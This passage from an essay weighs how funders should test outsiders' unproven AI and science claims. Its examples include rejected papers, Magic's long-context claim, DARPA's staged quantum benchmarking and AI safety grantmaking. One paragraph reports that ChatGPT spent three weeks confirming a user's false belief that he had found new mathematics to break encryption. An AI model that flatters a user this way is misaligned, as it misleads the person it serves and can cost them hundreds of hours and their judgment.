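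Gu and Dao (2023) made the kind of claim for Mamba, a language model design, that Subquadratic makes now, that computing needs would grow only in line with the length of the text. They put *Mamba* on arXiv on 1 December 2023, and ICLR 2024 rejected it. According to *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, by a forum user called river, reviewers wanted a comparison with an earlier design called H3, results on a standard long-text benchmark, and figures for memory use as well as speed. These were reasonable requests, much like the ones a funder should make. Gu and Dao ran the H3 comparison during the review and Mamba did better, but ICLR still rejected the paper.

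This delay was short too. A reply to river's post notes that another conference, COLM, accepted the paper later in 2024. By then most people in the field had probably heard of Mamba, since Latent Space's *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023) had described "particular excitement" about it within weeks of its release. In 2026 ICLR itself published *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*. The reviewers had some reason to be cautious, though, since *Mamba-3*, a later paper by Gu and Dao with Lahoti, Li and colleagues, still calls Transformers the standard.

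Katalin Karikó waited much longer. She spent much of the 1990s applying for grants to study messenger RNA, which carries cells' instructions for making proteins (Medical Xpress, 2023). In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut (Fortune, 2023). An official there said she was "not of faculty quality" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). She also tried venture capitalists in New York, without success, according to WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher*.

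The work continued after Karikó persuaded Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine, to join her, according to Deseret News (2023). *Nature* turned down their key paper without sending it to reviewers, and a less well-known journal published it in 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*. They started a company the next year, but PharmaVoice reports that it ran into a dispute with the university over intellectual property. Their technique went into the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020, and they shared a Nobel prize in 2023.

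Ten years passed between the demotion and the paper, but the grant panels didn't cause all of that delay. Fortune reports that the cells she injected with mRNA kept dying and she couldn't work out why. A reviewer in 1995 could have correctly said that the method didn't work. The mistake was deciding that finding out why wasn't worth funding. More money would probably have saved some years, though nobody can say how many.

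The two AI papers were each delayed by less than a year, because their authors could post the work publicly, had colleagues who read it and could resubmit it within months. An outsider whom nobody will endorse for arXiv has none of these advantages. Someone who needs a laboratory, or a large amount of computing, is in a position closer to Karikó's than to Mikolov's.

### Rejected work that stays lost

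Conferences have also rejected other work that later proved useful. *Position* (2025), which proposes that machine learning conferences publish refutations, mentions that NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, now a common way to train a small model on a large one's outputs. ICLR rejected the paper on Adam, an optimiser that newer ones struggle to beat, before reversing its decision. It also rejected a version of the Shampoo optimiser, which later won a competition for training algorithms.

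These examples show that good work can survive rejection but not how often it does, because nobody has a list of the sound ideas whose authors gave up.

Fan Huang (not the Huang who wrote *The Review Lottery*) made the best attempt to follow rejected papers in bulk, in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Huang examined all 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 rejected ones never reappeared on arXiv or at any indexed venue.

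That figure is probably too high. Fan Huang matched papers by title, so a paper republished under a new title could be counted as lost. The study's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It found 27,843 of the submissions in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. Even if these included all 11,213 accepted papers, at least 16,630 of the rejected papers, or 67%, were also in the database. Some of those records may be copies of the original submissions, which ICLR makes public. At least a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared elsewhere, which gives a lower estimate of the losses.

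Fan Huang scored how far each paper with enough citations to analyse redirected later research. The score is the distance between two positions that a computer learns for the paper in the citation network, one from the work it built on and one from the work that built on it. Accepted papers averaged 0.760 and rejected papers 0.762. The reviewers' mean scores had practically no correlation with this measure.

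The missing papers were probably not as good. Authors presumably abandon their weakest work first, and reviewers are fairly good at spotting weak papers. Fan Huang found a sign of this among the rejects that resurfaced, where papers that had narrowly missed acceptance had a median of about nine citations, compared with five for clear rejections. Still, if only 1% of the missing papers were important, that would be more than 100 papers in nine years.

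Fan Huang also compared the scores reviewers gave in each topic with the papers' later influence. Reviewers overrated fashionable topics, and state-space models, the family Mamba belongs to, were among the most overrated. They underrated quantum machine learning, active learning and safe reinforcement learning, which trains systems to avoid dangerous actions while they learn. They also underrated papers that connected separate topics. That should concern anyone who judges outsiders, because people from other fields often write such papers.

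If reviewers wrongly dismiss an idea, someone else may still find it, and the harm is then the delay until they do. If a moderator had ignored Liam Price's proof, an AI system would probably have produced another within a year or two, given how fast such systems are now working through Erdős's problems. The delay is much longer for ideas that need years of experiments before they work, as Karikó's did, because fewer people will try them.

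### What hype costs

Courts and regulators have added up some of the losses from false acceptances. The US Justice Department says investors put more than $40 million into Nate, the shopping app with the hidden workers, and lost nearly all of it. Theranos raised far more. But most doubtful claims never reach a court, and some are never resolved.

For example, Magic, the startup that Cuth compared with Subquadratic, announced a model called LTM-2-mini in August 2024. The announcement, *100M Token Context Windows*, equated 100 million tokens with about 750 novels. Magic said Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips per user just to hold its working memory at that length. Its evidence for LTM-2-mini was HashHop, a test it designed in which the model follows chains of random strings. LTM-2-mini scored between 85% and 100% after training on strings of that kind. Magic published the test but not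 the model.

The company had just raised $320 million, which brought its total to $465 million for a staff of 23, according to Data Phoenix. That is about $20 million per person. The company also said it was training a larger model. On 1 December 2026, LLM Reference's *Magic*, a directory of models, still listed the 2024 model as the company's latest. Such a directory can easily miss things, but the listing fits Cuth's finding that nobody outside the company seemed to be using the model.

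Nobody has shown that Magic's claim was false, but it has gone 27 months without a test that outsiders could check. As a result, investors can't tell whether to write the money off, and other researchers can't tell whether the approach is worth copying. A funding contract that required an outside tester to run the model on fresh questions would have given both groups an answer for a tiny fraction of $465 million.

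When a grant fails, a funder with a fixed budget loses both the money and the benefit of the project it turned away. Suppose the unknown developer's new training method has a 38% chance of working as claimed after the hidden test, and competes for a $1 million grant with a project that has a 90% chance of a $2 million net gain. Counting the $1 million lost if it fails, the second project is worth $1.7 million on average. If the developer's method would yield a net gain of $20 million, it is worth about $7 million on average and deserves the grant. If the gain would be only $2 million, the method is worth $140,000, and funding it sacrifices more than nine tenths of the other project's expected value. Open calls such as OpenAI's Fast Grants turn away most applicants, so there is usually another project to fund.

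Reviewers lose hours, and eventually other claimants are harmed too. When curl's exhausted maintainers stopped taking reports for July 2026, they also turned away people who had found real security vulnerabilities.

False announcements also harm honest outsiders by making reviewers trust them less. If a run of false announcements makes reviewers halve the starting probability they give to strangers' claims, the next honest outsider needs evidence about twice as strong to be taken as seriously. Reviewers are right to make this change if false claims really have become twice as common, but it still disadvantages an outsider who did nothing wrong.

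### How uneven are the returns?

Investors often defend their failures by saying one large success pays for them. This argument holds only if a few projects produce most of the value, which economists have tested.

F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compiled eight sets of data on inventions and new companies for *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (2000). For one set, researchers asked the owners of German patents what price they would have accepted for them. Other sets covered the licensing income of American universities and the returns on venture-backed startups. The most valuable tenth of each set accounted for between 48% and 93% of its total value.

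If the top tenth of projects produce 48% of the total value, an average project in that group is worth about 8 of the others. If they produce 93%, it is worth about 120. A funder can back dozens of failures for each success and still do well at 93%, but has to be more careful at 48%.

Figures from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, look similar. In more than 21,000 startup financings from 2004 to 2013, about 65% returned less than the investors had put in, and 4% returned at least ten times the investment. An investor who makes 20 such bets has a 56% chance of at least one return that large, and the chance rises to 98% with 100 bets. But only 0.4% of financings returned at least fifty times the investment, and an investor with 100 bets has a two-in-three chance of having none of those. Scherer and Harhoff also concluded that luck still affects the returns of a large portfolio.

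Both studies measure money that somebody collected, which can differ greatly from the value to everyone else, as it does for a free and widely useful method like word2vec. They also cover patents and companies that had already passed some screening, unlike a claim in a stranger's email that has a 2% chance of being true. Nobody has measured the skew for outsiders' AI claims.

When a few projects produce most of the returns, funders have reason to accept failures if nobody can identify the winners beforehand. Reviewers seem unable to pick them out among strong grant applications, whose scores hardly predicted later output. But skewed returns are a poor reason to skip a test that can identify winners. ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden tasks cost so little that funding a similar model without such a test would be unjustified, however the returns are distributed.

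### Why the balance depends on the judge

The only funder in a field should worry most about false dismissals, because a project it rejects usually stops. A charity with many other funders around it can be stricter, because it should count only the gain that wouldn't have happened without it. If the developer has a 90% chance of finding the money elsewhere, the charity's grant adds a tenth of the $20 million, and the probability it should require rises from 4.8% to 33%.

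That reasoning fails when the other funders all think alike. If each of ten judges independently had a 30% chance of backing a sound project, all ten would refuse it only about 3% of the time. Karikó's grant reviewers, her university, the New York investors and *Nature* all said no, probably in part because they shared the view that mRNA was a dead end. Ten judges who read the same reviews and trust the same experts may be little more likely than a single judge to back a sound project.

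A private investor can't count on others in the same way, since an investor who passes on a company misses its profits even if someone else invests. But one investor's mistake rarely matters to the world when hundreds of others can invest in the same company. The investor can also spread the risk across many companies, which a small foundation making three grants a year can't do.

Both mistakes do less harm when conferences make them than when the other judges do, because conference verdicts matter less than people think. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, treated peer review as a forecast of which papers would become highly cited. Citations soon after publication predicted this better than the venue did. A wrong rejection therefore does limited damage to a paper that people can already read. By the same logic, arXiv's endorsers can do more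 harm than conference reviewers, because a paper nobody can find gets no early citations.

A safety funder also has to consider that its endorsement may lead other people to rely on a defence that doesn't work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) from papers that ICLR had just accepted. Seven relied on a trick that made the usual attacks fail without making the model safer. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The conference hadn't met yet, so probably few people depended on the defences. But a company that had installed one and cancelled its other precautions would have been less safe than if it had never installed it.

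Suppose the developer's method is a safety method and a grant costs $1 million. Suppose also that if the funder endorses the method publicly and it fails, companies that relied on it will lose another $30 million. The rest of the example stays the same.

| Judge | Loss if false | Gain if true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only funder in the field | $1 million | $20 million | 4.8% |
| Charity among many funders | $1 million | $2 million | 33% |
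| Safety funder who also endorses the method | $31 million | $20 million | 61% |

At 38%, the safety funder should pay for the work and say nothing in public about whether it succeeds. That is harder than it sounds because applicants like to announce their grants and readers take a grant as a sign of approval. In the contract, the funder can require the applicant to state in any announcement that the method hasn't yet passed an independent test.

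### What claimants lose

Rejection hurts claimants emotionally as well as setting them back by months. Saining Xie's first paper as a doctoral student got scores of 8, 8 and 7 from NeurIPS, which rejected it anyway. The paper went to another conference, AISTATS, and won its Test of Time Award in 2025. Joanne, who tells the story on a forum, says the rejection stung him for years. In a blog post called *An ICML reject*, researchers say they found it psychologically difficult to build on their rejected work, and posted it online partly so they could take the next step.

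These people had colleagues, supervisors and another deadline in a few months. Many outsiders have none of these, so a single harsh refusal may end the project. Some decide in advance that there's no point in trying. When ICLR rejected Mamba, the prominent researcher Sasha Rush publicly asked what hope that left for others. Word2vec's lead author, Tomas Mikolov, told the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2021) that the pressure to publish discourages risky projects, and advised young researchers not to worry much about recognition. That advice is harder to follow without a salary like the one Google paid him.

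False encouragement can do more harm. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it, according to a New York Times investigation that August. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept saying yes. He wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them, and almost nobody answered. He stopped believing it when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him there was practically no chance that it was true. In November he sued OpenAI.

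Funders and moderators didn't start this, but their silence probably helped it continue. Someone in Brooks's position takes silence as a sign that the expert is busy, frightened, or hasn't understood. A refusal without a reason doesn't help much either. A plain negative answer from a source that hadn't spent three weeks agreeing with him did help, which is why eggsyntax tells claimants to take their idea to a fresh chatbot first.

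Writing to everyone at length would use up the hours reviewers are trying to save. Two sentences are usually enough if they include something the claimant can check without trusting the reviewer, such as a number the method should be able to factor but can't. A claimant with a sound idea can answer that in an afternoon, and the check gives other claimants a way to find out that their idea is wrong before they spend another 300 hours on it.

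## How should money be released while a claim is unproven?

Answering a reviewer's objections doesn't show that a claim is true. Staged funding lets a funder pay for a decisive check before releasing larger sums. A funder that receives many claims also has to decide how many true ones it is willing to drop by mistake.

### One hundred claims

Suppose a funder receives 100 claims like the unknown developer's, and 2 are true. An engineer first tests each system on hidden questions, at $2,000 per system. This screen passes 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, leaving about 1.6 true and 3.9 false. An independent team then retrains each remaining system at small scale, at $25,000 per system. This check passes 80% of the remaining true claims and 10% of the false ones, leaving about 1.7 claims, 77% of them true.

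The checking costs about $338,000. If a true claim brings a net gain of $20 million and a false one loses a $1 million grant, the batch is worth about $24.9 million on average after that cost. Funding all 100 claims unchecked would lose $58 million. The rates are illustrative, as they were for the single developer.

Ten such batches would contain 20 true claims, of which the screen would reject 4 and the second check about 3. The screen will tend to reject true claims that need more than $2,000 of computing, rely on code that runs only on the claimant's machine, or involve unconventional systems whose answers the grading code can't read. The second check will tend to reject methods with an undocumented step and methods whose gain is real but smaller than claimed.

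A funder could loosen the screen so that it passes 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones, or keep the strict screen and let anyone who fails the second check fix the problem and try once more.

| Design | Cost of checking | True claims that pass (of 2) | False claims that pass | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen, then second check | $338,000 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 77% |
| Looser screen, then second check | $615,000 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 51% |
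| Strict screen, second check, one retry | $434,000 | 1.54 | 0.74 | 67% |
| Second check on all 100 | $2.5 million | 1.60 | 9.80 | 14% |

The looser screen is worth its extra cost only if a true claim brings more than about $5.6 million. The retry finds slightly more true claims than the looser screen, costs less, and lets through half as many false ones. It is worth its cost once a true claim brings about $1.8 million. But the retry figures assume that true claims fail by bad luck, such as a missing file. A method that failed because its gain was too small will probably fail again.

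### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA has been paying to test extraordinary claims in quantum computing since 2023. Quantum computers use quantum physics to store information and could do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Several companies say they can build a useful one soon, while many scientists have expected it to take decades. Through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, DARPA is evaluating whether any design can be running by 2033 and produce computing worth more than it costs.

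According to DARPA, the programme has three stages.

| Stage | Length | Most a company can receive | What DARPA examines | Companies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | Whether the concept is plausible | 2 |
| B | About 12 months | $15 million | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed | 7 |
| C | About 36 months | $300 million | Whether the machine can be built as designed and works | 6 |

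At those limits, the 18 companies that entered Stage A in 2025 could cost at most $18 million in total, while the six now in Stage C could cost $1.8 billion. DARPA therefore still holds nearly all the money when it makes its early decisions.

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out Stage A payments of up to $150,000 after a kickoff meeting, $500,000 after a design review in month four and $350,000 for a final report. Each payment is for delivering a report, and DARPA decides separately, at its own discretion, whether the company moves to the next stage. A company that reports a problem still gets paid, though it may not advance. In Stage C, DARPA's payments can't exceed half of what the company spends on the project each year, so the company always has its own money at risk.

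The companies don't choose their testers. Stoutimore (2025), in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, counted more than 293 experts from 11 organisations besides DARPA. The pilot's testers came from places such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories and NASA's Ames Research Center, according to PsiQuantum, one of the companies tested. In Stage A, physicists examine the riskiest parts of a design, systems engineers rate the whole design on a five-level scale, and a third group estimates what the machine would be useful for.

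The pilot began with three companies, and only Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached its final phase. More than 50 experts had examined both designs before DARPA (2025) promoted them. Stoutimore says conventional wisdom had given neither company a serious chance. A funder that relied on general expert opinion would probably have turned both away in 2023.

DARPA (2023) picked Atom Computing as the third pilot company. Atom Computing dropped out of the pilot, but DARPA (2025) admitted it to Stage A of the larger programme two years later. In November 2025 DARPA promoted 11 companies to Stage B, and on 7 October 2026 it moved four of them, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, into Stage C (Stanciuc, 2026). DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

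No company has finished Stage C, so nobody yet knows how well the earlier stages worked for selecting companies. PsiQuantum had $31.8 million for the stage in September 2025 and a $125 million agreement in July 2026, but it had not publicly demonstrated a single logical qubit (one protected against errors). *PsiQuantum’s $125 Million DARPA Deal Buys Verification* (Ivezic, 2026), a consultant's analysis, treats the company's progress through the stages as "real signal", but Ivezic didn't change his forecast because of it.

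### What a pass tells outsiders

In June 2026 *Nature* published a critique by the physicist Henry Legg, who argued that what Microsoft presents as a new type of qubit might be noise. *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Microsoft's reply that DARPA had promoted the company after evaluating both its public and private results. Microsoft also published a technical rebuttal. Journals had already retracted earlier papers connected with Microsoft's programme.

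DARPA's experts may have seen private data that answer Legg's criticism, or they may have judged the design promising despite a weak experiment. Outsiders can't tell which, because DARPA reports its findings to other parts of the government and doesn't publish its reasons. A funder who wants others to learn from its evaluations should publish at least the pass mark and the result.

A funder's silence also causes trouble for companies that don't advance. DARPA passed over Rigetti for Stage B without a public explanation. Six months later, the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to buy up to $100 million of Rigetti's shares. Quantum Frontier's *We all want Quantum Benchmarks* suggests that Commerce may have wanted the company's chip factory, one of the few of its kind in the country, regardless of the merits of Rigetti's plan for a large machine. The newsletter also notes that companies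 cite their place on a government list in their next pitch to investors.

On 8 October, DARPA's parent department also announced a conditional commitment to lend PsiQuantum $150 million, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). DARPA's testers may be fair, but their department could lose money if PsiQuantum fails. A foundation that invests in a company and then tests it would have the same conflict of interest.

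The model needs some adjustment for outsider AI projects. IBM, Google and Microsoft are not outsiders, and DARPA's second criterion for a first application is whether the team can deliver. A lone developer couldn't pay half the cost. But most AI claims concern existing software, which a funder can run in a day, while DARPA spends its first 18 months examining designs for machines nobody has built.

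### Prizes, lotteries and a single yes

A funder who offers a prize for results doesn't have to guess who is right. The organisers of ARC Prize kept their 2025 Grand Prize money because nobody met the target. But entrants have to pay for their own attempts. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a reusable private spacecraft, and 26 teams together spent over $100 million trying to win it. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen backed the winners, who spent more than the prize was worth. A prize suits an outsider whose work is finished or cheap, but it doesn't help one who needs $25,000 of computing to find out whether an idea works.

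In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for those grants, though only 40% wanted it for other types. This is evidence that applicants tolerate lotteries, but it doesn't show that lotteries choose better projects. The argument for lotteries is that reviewers can't reliably rank strong proposals, so a draw saves time and keeps fame from influencing the choice. A lottery makes less sense when a $2,000 test would separate most of the true claims from the false ones. A funder could reasonably use one when more claims pass the screen than it can afford to check further.

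Funders can also let one enthusiastic reviewer approve a project over everyone else's objections, which protects unusual projects from a single hostile reviewer. Denmark's Villum Foundation gives each reviewer on its Villum Experiment programme one such vote and keeps applicants anonymous.

Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each backs a sound but strange project 30% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. If three must back a project for it to be approved, 16% of the sound projects get through, along with about 1% of the unsound ones. If one is enough, 83% of the sound projects get through, along with 41% of the unsound ones. A sound project is therefore about 19 times as likely to be approved as an unsound one under the first rule, but only about twice as likely under the second.

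One reviewer's yes is therefore a poor reason to release $1 million but a good reason to pay for a $2,000 test. The test can show at little cost that the reviewer was wrong, whereas nothing would correct the panel's mistake if it wrongly refused to fund the test.

### Grants that tolerate failure

The best evidence against releasing money in short stages comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and gives two more years of funding to those it drops at the first review. The NIH's usual grants are shorter, tie scientists to a defined project, and are hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH.

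The HHMI group published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also produced 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. We would expect more hits and more failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe "that short-term failure will not be punished."

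The study can't fully separate the effect of patient funding from HHMI's other advantages. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to look similar, but HHMI's selectors may have spotted promise that publication records didn't show. HHMI also gives more money and prestige. And every scientist in the study had already succeeded, so the results don't show what would happen if a funder gave strangers five years of patient funding.

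Staged checks suit applicants who say their system already works, because the funder can fairly test it this month. Someone who proposes to explore a question for three years has nothing to test yet, and monthly milestones would push them towards safe results, so a long grant suits them better. When an application contains both kinds of work, the funder can test the finished part and judge the rest as a research proposal.

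### What AI safety funders say and do

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record* (2012), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compared an idea's potential with its backers' history. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it practised "hits-based giving" and would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It thought a few enormous successes might account for most of philanthropy's impact. Coefficient Giving still compares its work to venture capital and argues that foundations can take risks that governments and businesses can't.

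Coefficient Giving has recently made grants quickly and mostly to people with a track record. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million to AI safety and related work in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Both men already had strong research reputations, and the grants fund future work, so there was no finished result to test.

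Strangers mostly have to look beyond Coefficient Giving, which usually finds its grants through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It has, however, launched *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders. The bulletin's rough figures put Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 at about $1.8 million. Manifund, where part-time grantmakers spend small budgets as they see fit, averaged about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, but the bulletin warns of delays while the fund reorganises. EA Funds, which launched a fund for transformative AI in August 2026, takes applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to be ones it wouldn't have thought to look for.

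Manifund has published outcomes for some of its grants. In 2023 four of its grantmakers gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calculates that this stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants. Also in 2023, $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

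These figures are encouraging, but Manifund chose the successes itself, in a post asking for donations. They also count money from later funders, which shows that those funders were impressed but not that the research was right. The main grantmakers in AI safety know one another, so their opinions aren't fully independent. Still, the cases support the usefulness of a tiny first grant, since $7,200 gave later funders some finished work to look at.

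Open Philanthropy's own hit rate is harder to find. Soon after the 2016 announcement, *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study and offered $1,500 to whoever would carry it out. A complete public count of the funder's successes and failures still doesn't seem to exist. Without one, nobody can tell whether the failures were a necessary part of finding hits or just bad grants.

### Gaming, slow ideas and delay

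A claimant who knows the next milestone will aim for it, and may end up with a system that passes the test and does little else. Hidden questions make this harder. DARPA's practice of paying for the material to be tested whatever the outcome also helps, because a claimant who needs the next payment to make rent has a strong reason to hide a bad run. A grant officer who has paid for two tests may also be reluctant to admit that the third failed, so the funder should write down the pass mark before the first payment and have somebody else apply it.

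A harder problem is that a fair test can reject a good idea that isn't ready. Katalin Karikó's messenger RNA work would have failed any fair test in 1995, even with a retry a month later. A funder can set aside part of its budget for small, fixed-term grants to such work, with no test partway through.

It can also make failure temporary. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) reports that Atom Computing left DARPA's pilot and is now in the final stage of its successor, and that DARPA reopened Stage A to newcomers in March 2026. Unlike a bare rejection, a statement such as "this version failed this test in May" leaves an outsider room to come back with a better version.

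Delay hurts outsiders more than companies with investors. The four companies that joined Stage C in October took 18 months to get there, and Stage C may take three more years. DARPA tries to avoid gaps by negotiating each stage before the previous one ends. AI funders are short of people to do this work. Coefficient Giving's recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers to vet the opportunities. Hiring outside engineers to run the checks would save the advisers some time.

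The funder can also pay claimants while they wait. In the example of the 100 claims, about five or six claimants reach the second check. If that check takes a month, giving each of them $10,000 to keep working adds about $55,000 to the $338,000. Even if a true claim is worth only $2 million, the payments are worthwhile if they keep one in fifty of the claimants who are right from giving up.
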